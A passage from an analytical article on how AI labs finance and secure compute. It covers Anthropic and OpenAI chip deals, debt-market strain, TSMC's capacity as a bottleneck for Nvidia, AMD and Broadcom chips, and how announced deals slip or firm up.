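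According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the plan's backers answer that chips keep their value when a customer fails because someone else can rent them, while sceptics reply that record demand has inflated the chips' current value. The sceptics have a point, since OpenAI or Anthropic would be most likely to default after demand for AI had fallen, when many other owners would be trying to rent out the same kinds of chips. The chips could also lose value if newer ones came out or if a lab found a way to train or run models with far less computing.

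Tan said the October deal showed that capital was available for this growth. But Broadcom guaranteed most of the lending, so the deal is weaker evidence than if the lenders had relied on Anthropic alone.

The share offering is better evidence for the suppliers' side. Investors paid about $93.5 billion, so even if that total includes the suppliers' $26 billion, others put in at least $67 billion. Anthropic also has real sales. According to EconoTimes, 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from cloud marketplaces, where companies buy Claude through their cloud provider. Much of that money passes through Anthropic's suppliers, but it comes from other companies paying to use Claude. Funding is therefore partly circular, which matters most if the labs' sales grow more slowly than their rent.

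Borrowing on this scale also strains the debt markets. Cembalest estimates that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by the end of August, including debts of separate companies whose data-centre leases they guarantee. Thompson notes that investors ordered less than twice the amount of bonds on sale in recent offerings from the large technology companies, down from five times in February. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) forecasts that hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion in 2027, so the labs will be competing for loans with the companies whose data centres they rent.

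### One manufacturer behind five suppliers

However much companies spend, they can't buy more chips than the factories make. TSMC produces the processors for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's Jalapeno. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC or another specialist then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. All five kinds of chip need processors, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one delays the finished accelerator.

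The chips don't all use the same production lines. Nvidia's Rubin, Trainium3 and Jalapeno use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TSMC is converting older lines to make more of these chips. AMD's MI450 is one of the first products on the newer 2-nanometre process, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026). AMD therefore avoids some of the competition for production capacity, but chips on a new process are riskier to make. Cerebras puts its memory on the wafer, so it doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, but TSMC makes that wafer too.

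A lab that changes designers can therefore still be limited by TSMC's capacity. Suppose TSMC can supply 30 gigawatts of chips in a year and has reserved 18 for Nvidia, 8 for Broadcom and 4 for AMD. A lab that moves a gigawatt from Nvidia to Broadcom gets its chips only if Broadcom has some of its 8 gigawatts unsold, and TSMC's total supply stays at 30. Buying from several designers helps when chips are scarce, because the lab can draw on several reservations, but it gives little protection if an earthquake or a blockade stops production in Taiwan.

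TSMC doesn't publish how it has divided its 2027 capacity among customers. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments suggest it holds the largest reservations, though that figure also covers memory and other parts. Broadcom has a long-term agreement with Google to develop and supply its future TPUs, and another that assures it of networking and other rack components until 2031. These agreements put Google ahead of new TPU customers, possibly including OpenAI, but they don't show how much capacity Broadcom has reserved at TSMC.

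TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, treats his customers' forecasts with caution. He joked on a July call that each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truths together is not a truth." One reason the combined forecasts can be too high is that several chip designers can plan for the same demand. If Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each expect to fill the same data hall for OpenAI, TSMC receives three forecasts for one set of chips. So TSMC also asks its customers' customers what they plan to buy and makes its own estimate.

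In January TSMC expected its AI business to grow by an average of just under 60% a year from 2026 to 2030. The chip companies expect faster growth. Nvidia forecasts 75% growth in fiscal 2028, Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double to $230 billion in its own fiscal 2028, and AMD's outlook implies that its data-centre sales will more than double in 2027. Higher prices could account for part of the difference, and Wei said in July that TSMC's growth rate was rising. If these don't account for all of it, some of the capacity announced for 2027 and 2028 will be late, whichever company designed the chips.

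TSMC is spending another $100 billion on four more factories in Arizona, but it hasn't decided how fast to build them. They are unlikely to help with deliveries in 2027.

### Deals that slip or change

Large compute orders have already changed after companies announced them. Hyperscalers cancelled or delayed some Blackwell racks, and OpenAI's letter with Nvidia lapsed. Some of Microsoft's rented GPU capacity has also arrived late.

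Data-centre sites are a growing cause of delay. In September Cembalest reported more delays and more local opposition, "even in Texas", which had just imposed a temporary moratorium on data centres. Texas matters to OpenAI because Oracle's Abilene campus is there, though a ban on new projects would affect later sites more than those already running.

In 2025 OpenAI promised Oracle about $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. The price is ordinary, at about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, but the full capacity will arrive on time only if OpenAI's revenue, Oracle's borrowing and the construction all go to plan. Cembalest objected that OpenAI didn't yet earn the money, that Oracle hadn't built the data centres, and that Oracle's debt was already five times its equity, while Amazon's was half its equity.

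Announced deals can also become firmer. When Broadcom disclosed Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs in April, the capacity depended on Anthropic's success, according to a summary by Boardroom Alpha. By October Anthropic had non-cancelable leases with Broadcom, apparently for much of the same hardware. The Nvidia letter was about as firm as the TPU deal when the companies announced it, but it did not become a contract for the chips it described.

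J.P. Morgan's percentages would change only if some suppliers delivered a smaller fraction of their announced capacity than others. If every supplier delivered three-quarters of its announced gigawatts, Nvidia's share would still be 39%. In the reconstructed 40-gigawatt count, that share would rise to 43% if AMD stopped after 2 gigawatts, and to 44% if Broadcom delivered only half of its custom chips. If both happened, it would be 50%.

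AMD and Broadcom carry more of this risk, because most of their gigawatts depend on chips that they and OpenAI haven't finished designing. Nvidia already ships Vera Rubin in volume, and the most uncertain part of its total is the Ohio campus, which still needs new power plants. Building a power plant usually takes longer than designing a chip, but a lab can move GPUs to another site. If a custom chip fails, the lab can't switch to another company's chip without changing its software and, often, its racks.
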